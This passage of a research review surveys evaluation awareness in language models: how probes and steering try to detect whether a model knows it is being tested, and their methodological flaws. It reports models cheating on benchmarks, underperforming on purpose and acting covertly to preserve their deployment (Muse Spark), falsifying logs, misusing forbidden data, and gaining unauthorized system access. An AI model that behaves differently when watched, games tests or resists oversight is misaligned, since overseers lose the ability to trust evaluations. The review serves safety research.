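Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using a method much like the one for the defection probes. They used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options, and ran every question once with each answer filled in. At each of the model's 80 layers, they computed a direction as the difference between the mean "yes" and mean "no" activations at the answer letter. They balanced the letters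 across the two answers so that the direction could not simply encode A versus B.

To score a new prompt, the researchers projected the activation at every token onto the direction and averaged the results. They tested this on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of the prompts were labeled "testing" and half "deployment". At the best layer, the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The researchers chose the layer using the same dataset, which probably inflated the result a little.

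Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on existing tests for deception. It classified all of the insider-trading prompts and 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts as test-like, but only 37% of the short role-play scenarios. They concluded that many safety tests may look artificial to models. The probe also misclassified some real user requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

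Other researchers build the direction from announcements, which also requires choosing the wording. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of "real user" and "AI evaluator" prompts. At the best layer, their direction separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models they studied.

### Two scaling studies

If such a probe measures a property of the model, one can ask whether larger models have more of it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and gave each model one number:

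score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

Perfect separation scores 0.5. Because the score is an absolute value, an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, so a direction is not penalized for ranking tests below ordinary requests.

Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the score rises with model size along a power law, and suggested using the trend to forecast future models' awareness. They left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size, and cited reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data. They also found that gpt-oss-20b scored much higher with its default chat template (the text that marks where each message begins and ends) than with two alternatives.

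*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same method on 11 models and found a different trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. Across the six Qwen 2.5 models, it went up and down, with a high of 0.792 at 3 billion and a low of 0.690 at 7 billion. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from the smallest Llama 3.2 model. When Manek asked that model to classify the same prompts in words, it was right 50.8% of the time, and 40% of its replies were unusable.

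Across all 11 models in Manek's data, the correlation between the best AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives the corresponding correlation for Chaudhary and colleagues as +0.60. The two sets of models do not overlap, so both trends could be correct for the models tested. Both could also be artifacts of the method.

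### Context or format?

Tests and real requests usually differ in layout as well as purpose. A benchmark question often has four lettered options, which are rare in user messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose using four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Two of the sets were the usual benchmark questions and opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, matched for length. For the third, another language model rewrote the real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. The fourth, a stand-in for tests in casual language, used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. The table gives the share of each set that two probes classified as evaluation.

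| Probe trained on | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Real requests, casual format | Real requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two usual sets | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected benchmark format almost perfectly, and its errors were nearly the same at every layer reported. When the other language model rewrote the real requests in a formal, academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to the template rather than the tone.

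An auditor who relied on this probe could mistake a student's multiple-choice homework question for a test. More seriously, a casually worded test would get a low score even if the model had recognized it, and the auditor might then take the model's good behavior as typical of ordinary use.

Training on all four sets breaks the link between format and label, and the error on reformatted requests falls from 94.5% to 7.2%. So the activations do contain something that separates the test prompts from the real requests when the layout is similar. It is less clear whether the model recognizes a test. The held-out prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned what each dataset is like. The perfect result on MuTual makes this explanation hard to dismiss, because those prompts contain only an opening line of dialogue, without the actual problem, and give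 a model little reason to suspect a test.

Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. The model may not recognize those prompts as tests, or it may recognize them and the probes failed to detect that. We can't tell which without knowing what the model recognized.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël kept the task text the same and varied the announcement. Six evaluation framings describe settings such as a benchmark, a certification or a trial under human supervision, and six deployment framings describe settings such as customer support or a coding tool. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 directions per model, all scored on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

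The next table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. Every row uses the same evaluation framing, a supervised trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
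| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they wrote the first framing, but that it shrinks if they wrote the third. The correlations make these trends look firmer than they are, because the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and they ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes both published values.

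Four models are very few for a correlation, so the trends might have been noise. To check, Noël split the test prompts in half and fitted the trend for each pair of framings on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard adjustment for the smaller number of prompts. The trend for each pair is therefore fairly repeatable, though it varies from pair to pair.

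The correlations also ranged from negative to positive in two other families, Qwen3 (six sizes) and OLMo-2 (four sizes). The correlation was positive for 67% of the pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, so there may be a real increase with size. But a researcher who picked one pair at random would still get a negative correlation about a third of the time in Qwen3 and a sixth of the time in OLMo-2.

The directions differed too. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings but separate halves of the tasks, their cosine similarity was 0.9995. For directions from different pairs, it was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The high similarity within a pair is weak evidence that the directions are valid. The same task text appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its effect cancels out, and even a single task gives nearly the same direction as the full set. A direction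 can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable within one study and still depend on which framing sentences the researcher wrote.

A similarity of 0.37 is well above what unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the framings share something. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in the directions to a component common to all the pairs, 39.9% to the choice of evaluation framing and 31.5% to that of deployment framing. The common component might be a representation of being tested, or of something simpler that the evaluation framings have in common, such as talk of scrutiny.

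### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Suppose two models, A and B, each get a score under two framings. If A scores 0.25 under both and B scores 0.15 under both, all the variation comes from the model. If both models score 0.25 under the first framing and 0.15 under the second, it all comes from the framing.

Now suppose A scores 0.25 under the first framing and 0.15 under the second, while B scores 0.15 and 0.25. Both models average 0.20, and so do both framings. All of the variation comes from the interaction between model and framing, so which model looks more aware depends on the framing used.

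A variance decomposition does the same for a larger table, such as Noël's, which covered four Qwen2.5 models, 36 pairs of framings and four blocks of test prompts. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the interaction between model and framing accounted for far more. For example, the smallest model had the highest score under 11 of the 36 pairs, and the largest model under 14. Differences between models accounted for 2.3% to 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3, depending on the chat template, and 13.1% in OLMo-2.

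For comparing models, the important quantity is how much of the variation in a comparison reflects the models themselves:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + P/n + R/(k × n))

Here M is the variance between models, F is the interaction between model and framing, P is the interaction between model and test prompts, and R is what remains. The study uses k framings and n blocks of prompts. The formula omits any framing effect that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change how the models compare.

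The usual design, with one framing and one block of prompts, had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding test prompts removes P and R but leaves F, so even an unlimited number would raise reliability only to 0.021, which implies that F is about 47 times as large as M. Adding framings helps much more, with a limit of 0.541. Noël estimates that a study would need about nine framings to reach 0.80, a conventional standard, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the variances measured in OLMo-2, the estimate is ten.

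The 0.8% alone does not show that the instrument is bad, because even a perfect instrument would find almost no variance between the four models if they were equally good at recognizing tests. Stronger evidence is that the models rank in different orders under different framings, and that these orders are repeatable. The exact shares depend on which framings Noël chose to write, and they come from only four models.

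Even with the wording fixed, small technical choices can change the results. Noël compared 12 implementations that all fit the published description of the method but differed in details such as which layers they included and whether they cut long prompts short. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point in the project, a change in the invisible characters that end each line alone reversed the sign of a main result.

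Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late in the network to early as models grow. Noël found that the scores are often nearly level across many layers, which makes the best one hard to identify. Resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case. The shift with model size may be real, but this method can't establish it.

### What the test prompts measure

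The 400 test prompts have the same weakness that Devbunova found in the training data. The "testing" half consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" half consists of real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993, using words like "choice" for testing and "write" and "message" for deployment. Nguyen and colleagues checked length and special characters, which are much weaker cues.

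Unlike the probes, the word counter learned from the labels of these prompts, so its success doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording. Noël therefore ran a more direct control, using a coin flip for each question about being evaluated to decide whether to swap the "yes" and "no" activations before averaging. The resulting direction has no consistent meaning, but at its best layer it still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Nguyen and colleagues had found that random directions scored close to 0.5, but they tested those directions at one fixed layer, although they had chosen among layers for the real direction.

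Noël ran this control with two prompt layouts because Manek's published code contains both. One model beat the control by two standard deviations with one layout, and two different models did with the other.

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up better. After Noël subtracted what a score gains from picking the best of many layers, the correlation fell only from +0.60 to +0.56. But Noël could not repeat the tests of wording or the coin-flip control on those 15 models, so we don't yet know whether the trend would pass these harder checks.

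### Checking probes against what the model recognized

All of these studies label each prompt by its source, which is a poor measure of whether the model thinks it is being tested. A model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or an odd message from a real user for a test.

One alternative is to compare the probe with what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues did this on 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark, using another language model as a judge to score how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, about as high as random directions reached. However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, so there was little variation for any probe to predict.

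Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to get a better label for when a model believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print the symbol "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep printing the symbol but stop discussing tests in its written reasoning.

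The symbol seems to reflect more than the question's format. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not, the rate was below 1% on all 14 datasets in that comparison.

The researchers then built ten probes on the original model and tested whether they could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. At the best position, just before the model began to reason, the four directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets, close to guessing. One of the four used the same 16 pairs as Heidari and colleagues and had a median of 0.485. It reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but the prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

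The best of the ten probes came from examples where the original model had written that it might be facing a test or a test question. Its median score was 0.661. It scored 0.794 on real user conversations but near chance on two other datasets. Donnelly and colleagues also tried a method that translates activations into likely words. The best of its 22 versions had a median score of 0.717.

The symbol is an imperfect label too. It tracks the cues of exam-style questions much more closely than suspicions about why someone is asking, and it rarely appears on agent tasks, even when the system prompt announces an evaluation. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would make probes built on the original model less accurate. Still, this should have been one of the easier settings for a probe because the cues in these prompts were conspicuous. Adding the 16-pair direction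 to the activations changed how often the symbol appeared, so a direction can influence a behavior even when it fails to predict it.

Another encouraging result comes from *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, in which Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in contexts that resemble tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning to remove every detectable mention of a test. Probes trained only on contrasts unrelated to coding still separated test from deployment contexts during the models' responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

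Features specific to the training subject can't easily explain that transfer. But the label is again the context the researchers supplied, so the probes could be detecting prompt cues common to both subjects.

### What a sound probe would need

Devbunova and Noël both criticize a way of measuring whether models represent being tested, but neither argues that models fail to represent it. There is other evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, 12 models read transcripts and answered questions about whether each transcript came from an evaluation, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage".

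Asking the model has some of the same problems as probing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Which model had written the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how test-like they seemed. A correct answer also shows only that a model can recognize a test when asked, and it may not have done so during the original task.

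A reliable probe for test awareness needs training data in which format doesn't predict the label, so the data should include casually worded tests and real requests that look like exam questions. Researchers should evaluate the probe on entire datasets left out of training, because held-out prompts from the training datasets can't show whether it learned to detect testing or only to recognize the dataset a prompt came from. They should also check that a classifier using only word counts can't solve the test set.

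To compare models, researchers would need around ten framings, varied on both the evaluation and deployment sides, and should publish the score for each. They should also run meaningless directions through the same pipeline, including the choice of the best layer. They should use separate data to choose the layer and threshold, and publish the method in full, down to details as small as line endings.

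Passing all these checks would show only that a probe separates two kinds of context. To show that it detects whether the model recognizes a test, researchers need a label that marks this recognition on individual prompts, like the symbol in the model organism, and they need to validate that label separately. If a probe worked on several such models built in different ways, its results would be much more credible on a model that gives no sign of whether it has recognized a test.

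## Does an internal sense of being tested change what a model does?

A model could represent the difference between a test and real use without ever acting on it. To check whether it does act on it, researchers steer the model by subtracting a "this is a test" direction from its activations during a test, and see whether its behavior changes. An auditor also wants to know whether the steered model behaves as the unsteered model would in deployment, but for most models there is no record of that behavior for comparison.

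### A model organism with a known answer

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* by building a model whose behavior they could measure in both testing and deployment. They gave it the same harmless habit that Montoya and colleagues used, adding type hints to Python code more often in testing.

The researchers first continued pretraining on documents about the model. According to these documents, the model uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and one particular cue always means that it is being evaluated. The researchers then used expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own best answers, to reinforce the use of type hints in evaluation settings.

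The researchers took the steering direction from the original model, before any of this training. When they steered the trained model with it, the model wrote code as it did in deployment, even with the cue still in the prompt. Telling the model in the prompt that it was deployed did not have this effect. One likely reason is that the documents had taught the model to treat the cue as conclusive, so the statement was weaker evidence. Steering changes the model's internal sense of whether it is being tested without having to outweigh the cue.

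Because the direction came from the original model, which had never learned the habit or the cue, the result suggests that the habit came to depend on a representation of testing that the model already had. A direction from the trained model might have encoded the planted habit itself, in which case subtracting it would remove type hints without affecting any recognition of a test. Auditors can also use this method in practice, since a developer usually has a copy of its model from before the suspect training.

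But this is a favorable case, because the documents stated the rule in words, which ties the habit to the concept of evaluation. A model that learned good test behavior through reinforcement learning might instead have linked it to dozens of small cues, with no single concept to subtract. Type hints are also a matter of style, while deciding whether to help with something harmful may depend on much more of the network.

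### Open models are easier to read than to move

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open models, none of which had a planted habit. They asked the models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

The models' activations separated the two kinds of context much better than their answers did. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying them from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones. Word counts alone nearly separate the two halves of that dataset, so the probe's score is weak evidence that the model recognized a test. But it shows that the activations contained a strong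 signal that steering might use.

Single-layer steering of the internal sense of being tested had very little effect on how well Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B distinguished tests from deployment, changing the AUROC by at most 0.017. This AUROC does not measure how often a model does something harmful, so the result does not show that harmful behavior would have stayed the same.

Nayan and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 at once, and the effects were much larger. The model's AUROC at classifying transcripts fell by up to 0.123. On a second task, it labeled every deployment prompt as an evaluation. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the success rate moved by 7.5 percentage points (15 requests) in either direction. Random vectors of matching size had none of these effects.

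Two things could explain why steering at several layers worked better than steering at one. If an experimenter removes a signal at one layer, later layers may rebuild it from the prompt, and steering at those layers too would counteract that. Alternatively, the additions at three layers accumulate, so the model may simply have been steered more strongly. The single-layer and multi-layer tests used different models, so the experiments can't show that the number of layers made the difference, let alone which explanation is right.

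On HarmBench, steering Llama toward "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, and steering it toward "deployment" had the opposite effect. If models behaved well because they recognized tests, steering toward "evaluation" should have reduced compliance. Perhaps Llama treats harmful text as having no consequences in a test, or perhaps the steering direction mostly represents prompt format. On prompts that separate format from purpose, the same model classified tests with an AUROC of 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

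Changing the prompt gave a different pattern. Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with the original wording, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it announced that a grader would assess the response. Both statements reduced compliance by nearly the same amount, so the average effect can't be a response to the difference between tests and reality. Both may have served as a warning that the answer matters, which would explain the effect better.

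Calling a situation hypothetical affected models differently. It raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points. In a distilled DeepSeek model, it lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7% over 2,587 pairs of prompts, but compliance only rose from 11.2% to 11.4% because nearly all of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. The DeepSeek model's loss of safety therefore looks larger when measured by refusals than by compliance.

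Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures across the models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. Among these models, those that were better at recognizing tests tended to change their compliance less with the framing (rank correlation −0.79, or −0.77 after adjusting for size).

Effects also differ between models. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered open reasoning models toward and away from test awareness. Nayan and colleagues cite this paper alongside figures for QwQ-32B, where steering in one direction raised the share of responses that mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0%, and steering in the other lowered it to 0.8%. A version of the paper's abstract titled *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports a significant effect on safety that varied by model. An auditor therefore can't assume that an effect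 measured in one model will have the same size or sign in another.

### How steering can mislead

Steering can show that a direction can influence behavior, but not that it does so in ordinary use. An auditor can draw conclusions about deployment from steering only if the direction represents recognition of a test, rather than something that accompanies it, and the altered activations resemble those in real use.

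The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are both 0 on ordinary requests and never go below 0. On coding tests the first number rises to 6, and on chat tests the second does. With equally many tests of each kind, the average test is at (3, 3), so the difference of means is v = (3, 3). Subtracting it from each kind of test gives

coding test: (6, 0) − (3, 3) = (3, −3)

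chat test: (0, 6) − (3, 3) = (−3, 3)

The average of these results is (0, 0), which is the right value for ordinary requests, but neither prompt is close to it. The coding test keeps half of its test signal, and its second number takes a value the model never produces on its own. Doubling the strength removes the rest of the signal but pushes the second number to −6, and training did not prepare the later layers for such values. If the model then misbehaves, the cause may be these unusual inputs rather than the missing test signal.

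An experimenter can look for this by comparing steered activations with activations on real requests, one kind of task at a time, and by checking that the model still performs ordinary tasks normally. Random vectors are only a partial control. If they don't produce the same effect, the direction is special in some way, but a direction for exam formatting or general suspicion could pass the same check.

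A more specific control is to steer the model on requests it already treats as real. If the direction represents only recognition of a test, removing it should make little difference on these requests, provided the steering is weak enough to keep the activations in their usual range. If misbehavior rises on them too, the direction also supports good behavior outside tests, and the result can't be used to estimate how much the model's behavior differs between tests and real use.

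### Anthropic's steering experiments

Frontier models are a harder case than the type-hint model because nobody knows in advance how they should behave once the test signal is gone. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an initial effort to audit such a model through its internal representations. The researchers found features that had become more active over training on honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving. People had labeled one of them "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers inhibited features like this one and reran an automated audit.

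In one scenario, Claude had to train a content filter to beat a benchmark and had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "DO NOT USE". Without steering, it left the data out, citing the warning and the users' lack of consent. With the feature inhibited, it still acknowledged that using the data violated the policy, but used it anyway.

In another scenario, Claude managed mining equipment and discovered that toxic runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a probable test and declined to take part. Declining would count as good behavior, but it is little evidence of what Claude would do at a real mine. With the feature inhibited, Claude kept production going after learning that 47 patients had arrived at a clinic with acute poisoning.

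Single transcripts vary by chance, but the overall results also showed more concerning behavior in settings where Claude mentioned tests less often. The rates of such behavior never exceeded those of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the experiments did not uncover a model that was well behaved only in tests.

The researchers then asked whether the features also explain behavior without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 honeypot prompts, because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few other runs remained. Among the runs in which the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. The prediction was weaker still when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone, which contain no information from the model's response. Anthropic concludes that the features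 explain a small part of the variation in behavior.

This follow-up is valuable because it tests natural behavior, which steering alone cannot do. The two results are compatible because a feature can have a strong effect when someone suppresses it and still matter little in ordinary runs, where it varies much less and many other things affect the outcome.

The features' function is also unclear. Anthropic points out that recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without the model trying to deceive anyone. Inhibiting the features would remove that reminder, so the model would still behave worse. A feature for "suspicious content" might also help a model notice dubious requests from real users, in which case inhibiting it would remove a safeguard that works in deployment too.

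Anthropic raised a version of this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card's finding that inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other tests. Claude might therefore be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how Claude recognizes misuse, in which case it would also do this with real requests.

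Thezvi remarks that this should not be very hard to test, and the control on real requests described above is one way to do so. Thezvi also notes that the steering made Claude mention tests less often but, at least on some measures, had little effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. If so, the steered runs may have kept some of the awareness that the steering was supposed to remove, and the measured effect would be too small.

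Later system cards describe similar effects. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used three directions built from contrasting prompts and reported a modest rise in deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors did, but that evaluation awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". These consistent results are somewhat reassuring, but they come from the developer's own experiments, which share a method whose success no one has been able to check against deployment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

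### A count of awareness is not a measure of its effect

Anthropic also published a count for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

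Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the wording makes even this figure hard to interpret, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

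The criticism still applies to the scoring scale, even though a high score requires a connection between the model's awareness of being tested and a choice. The judge infers that connection from one transcript, and nobody reran the scenario without the awareness to see whether the choice would have been different. The choice might also be harmless. A model that recognizes a test and asks for clarification could score as high as one that recognizes a test and decides not to steal.

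The missing number makes a large difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its audit transcripts, all of them among the 57% with scores below 6. If awareness prevented nothing, the rate without it would still be 2%. If the other 43% would have had the same misbehavior rate as the low-scoring transcripts, the overall rate would be 2/57, or about 3.5%. If awareness prevented misbehavior in all of the other 43%, the rate would be 45%. The observed 2% is compatible with all three rates, though the last is an extreme case.

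Cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not one expects a test. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may recognize a test but should behave the same either way. A model that recognized every test could therefore still be evaluated reliably if recognition never changed its behavior. To check for invariance, auditors have to vary the model's evidence that it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

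### One line about a benchmark

In a small experiment from the same month, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) did this by adding one sentence to the start of the prompt in a honeypot where models can take a forbidden shortcut. The sentence told models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The experiment tested Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards.

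| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

This is direct evidence of a conditional behavior, and it doesn't depend on interpreting activations. An auditor who had used only the version with the line would have concluded that Fable 5.2 almost never cheats here. However, the result comes from one honeypot and one wording, and peralice calls the research, which was done in a couple of days, very tentative. Peralice also described the model as "very, very paranoid" in the original title, but withdrew that description after a reader's comment.

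*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a much larger behavioral study, shows why a result based on one sentence needs replication. Across about 32,000 runs of six models, labels for whether a prompt resembled a test predicted changes in refusal. But none of the individual clauses the author inserted had a significant effect by itself after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt's framing was a more reliable predictor than what the models wrote about tests in their reasoning.

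Peralice ran another check that helps to explain the Fable result. On a broader set of honeypots without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Peralice then gave Fable 5.2 a task with exploitable flaws from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark of technical skill, and raised the target score so that honest work would not easily reach it. It cheated by doing work outside the timed part of the program and by tailoring its solution to the evaluation data.

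Fable 5.2 did not behave well on Terminal-Bench, which is also a well-known test, so recognizing a test does not seem to be enough to make it behave well. It may behave well only when somebody seems to be measuring honesty. The added line fits that description because it mentioned a benchmark that measures behavior rather than skill. Other explanations remain possible, because the Terminal-Bench task also differed from the honeypots in content and difficulty.

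### The objective a model infers

OpenAI reported similar evidence in November 2026. Six models did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable production cases, and the objective a model inferred mattered more than the fact that it was being tested. The evaluations therefore understated how safely the models behaved in production, whereas the usual worry is that models hide bad behavior during tests and evaluations overstate their safety.

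A model may refuse to break into a system if it infers that the test is checking for refusals, but may break in if it infers that the test is a puzzle. A probe for test recognition would give the same reading in both cases.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an account of an experiment in which testers planted fake metadata in some of GPT-5's tasks to change their apparent objective. GPT-5 refused more often when the metadata labeled the task as an evaluation of dangerous cyber capabilities or listed refusal as the desired behavior. Its final answers rarely mentioned the metadata, though its written reasoning seems to have contained signs that it recognized an evaluation.

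An earlier OpenAI paper, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), describes how this kind of reasoning can develop in training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody outside the scenario will grade or oversee the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

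In one comparison, the model took a question-and-answer test that was identified as an evaluation in both versions of the prompt. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, scoring below the same threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation rose sharply over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. Since the model knew it was being tested in both versions, the consequences attached to the score made the difference.

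More reasoning about oversight (metagaming) did not reliably mean better behavior. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board a falsified copy of its own survey answers, metagaming increased over the course of training, while the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs in the version of o3 from late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its other reasons.

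A model can openly identify a test and still misbehave. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned tests more often than any other model the evaluation company Apollo Research had seen. Muse Spark described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots" but still acted covertly and underperformed on purpose to preserve its deployment.

Expecting a simulation can even contribute to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Nobody has rerun these cases with prompts that describe the systems as real, so it is unclear how much the expectation contributed. Still, the incidents show why an auditor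 should not assume that a model will be more careful when it believes it is being tested.

A single axis from "deployment" to "test" may therefore be the wrong one to steer along. Subtracting that direction might remove several inferences at once, such as "someone is grading my honesty" and "no real person can get hurt". These can have opposite effects on behavior, so the average change could be modest even if each inference had a large effect. It would be more informative to build separate directions for what a model infers about the grader, the stakes and whether the setting is real, and to check each direction on prompts that vary only that factor.

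### Comparing tests with production

A developer can also measure the gap without a theory of what the model recognizes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take de-identified conversations with a recently deployed model, keep the first part of each unchanged, and let the new model continue from there. Because the user's messages came from real use, the new model sees few of the cues that reveal an artificial test. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* adds that many of the company's older evaluations also draw on production traffic, which avoids the same problem.

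Replayed conversations would give steering experiments a comparison they have lacked since the type-hint model. A developer could measure how often a model assists misuse in replayed traffic, then steer the same model on artificial misuse tests and see whether its rate of assistance moves toward the rate in replayed traffic. If steering had this effect for several behaviors, with the steering strength fixed in advance, developers would have good reason to trust it on behaviors too rare or too dangerous to observe in production.

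Comparing a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary traffic requires similar requests in both. Safety tests concentrate on difficult cases, so a model could do worse on them without recognizing that it is being tested. Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats, because a new model may take an action that the old one didn't, and the developer then has to simulate the outside world's response. Replay also misses any trigger that does not occur in the recorded traffic.

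## Can auditors find behavior kept for certain users, topics or tests?

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to score because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. Researchers avoid this problem with an auditing game, in which one party trains a hidden behavior into a model and another looks for it with a fixed set of tools and limited time. Since the first party knows what the hidden behavior is, it can count how often each tool leads to it.

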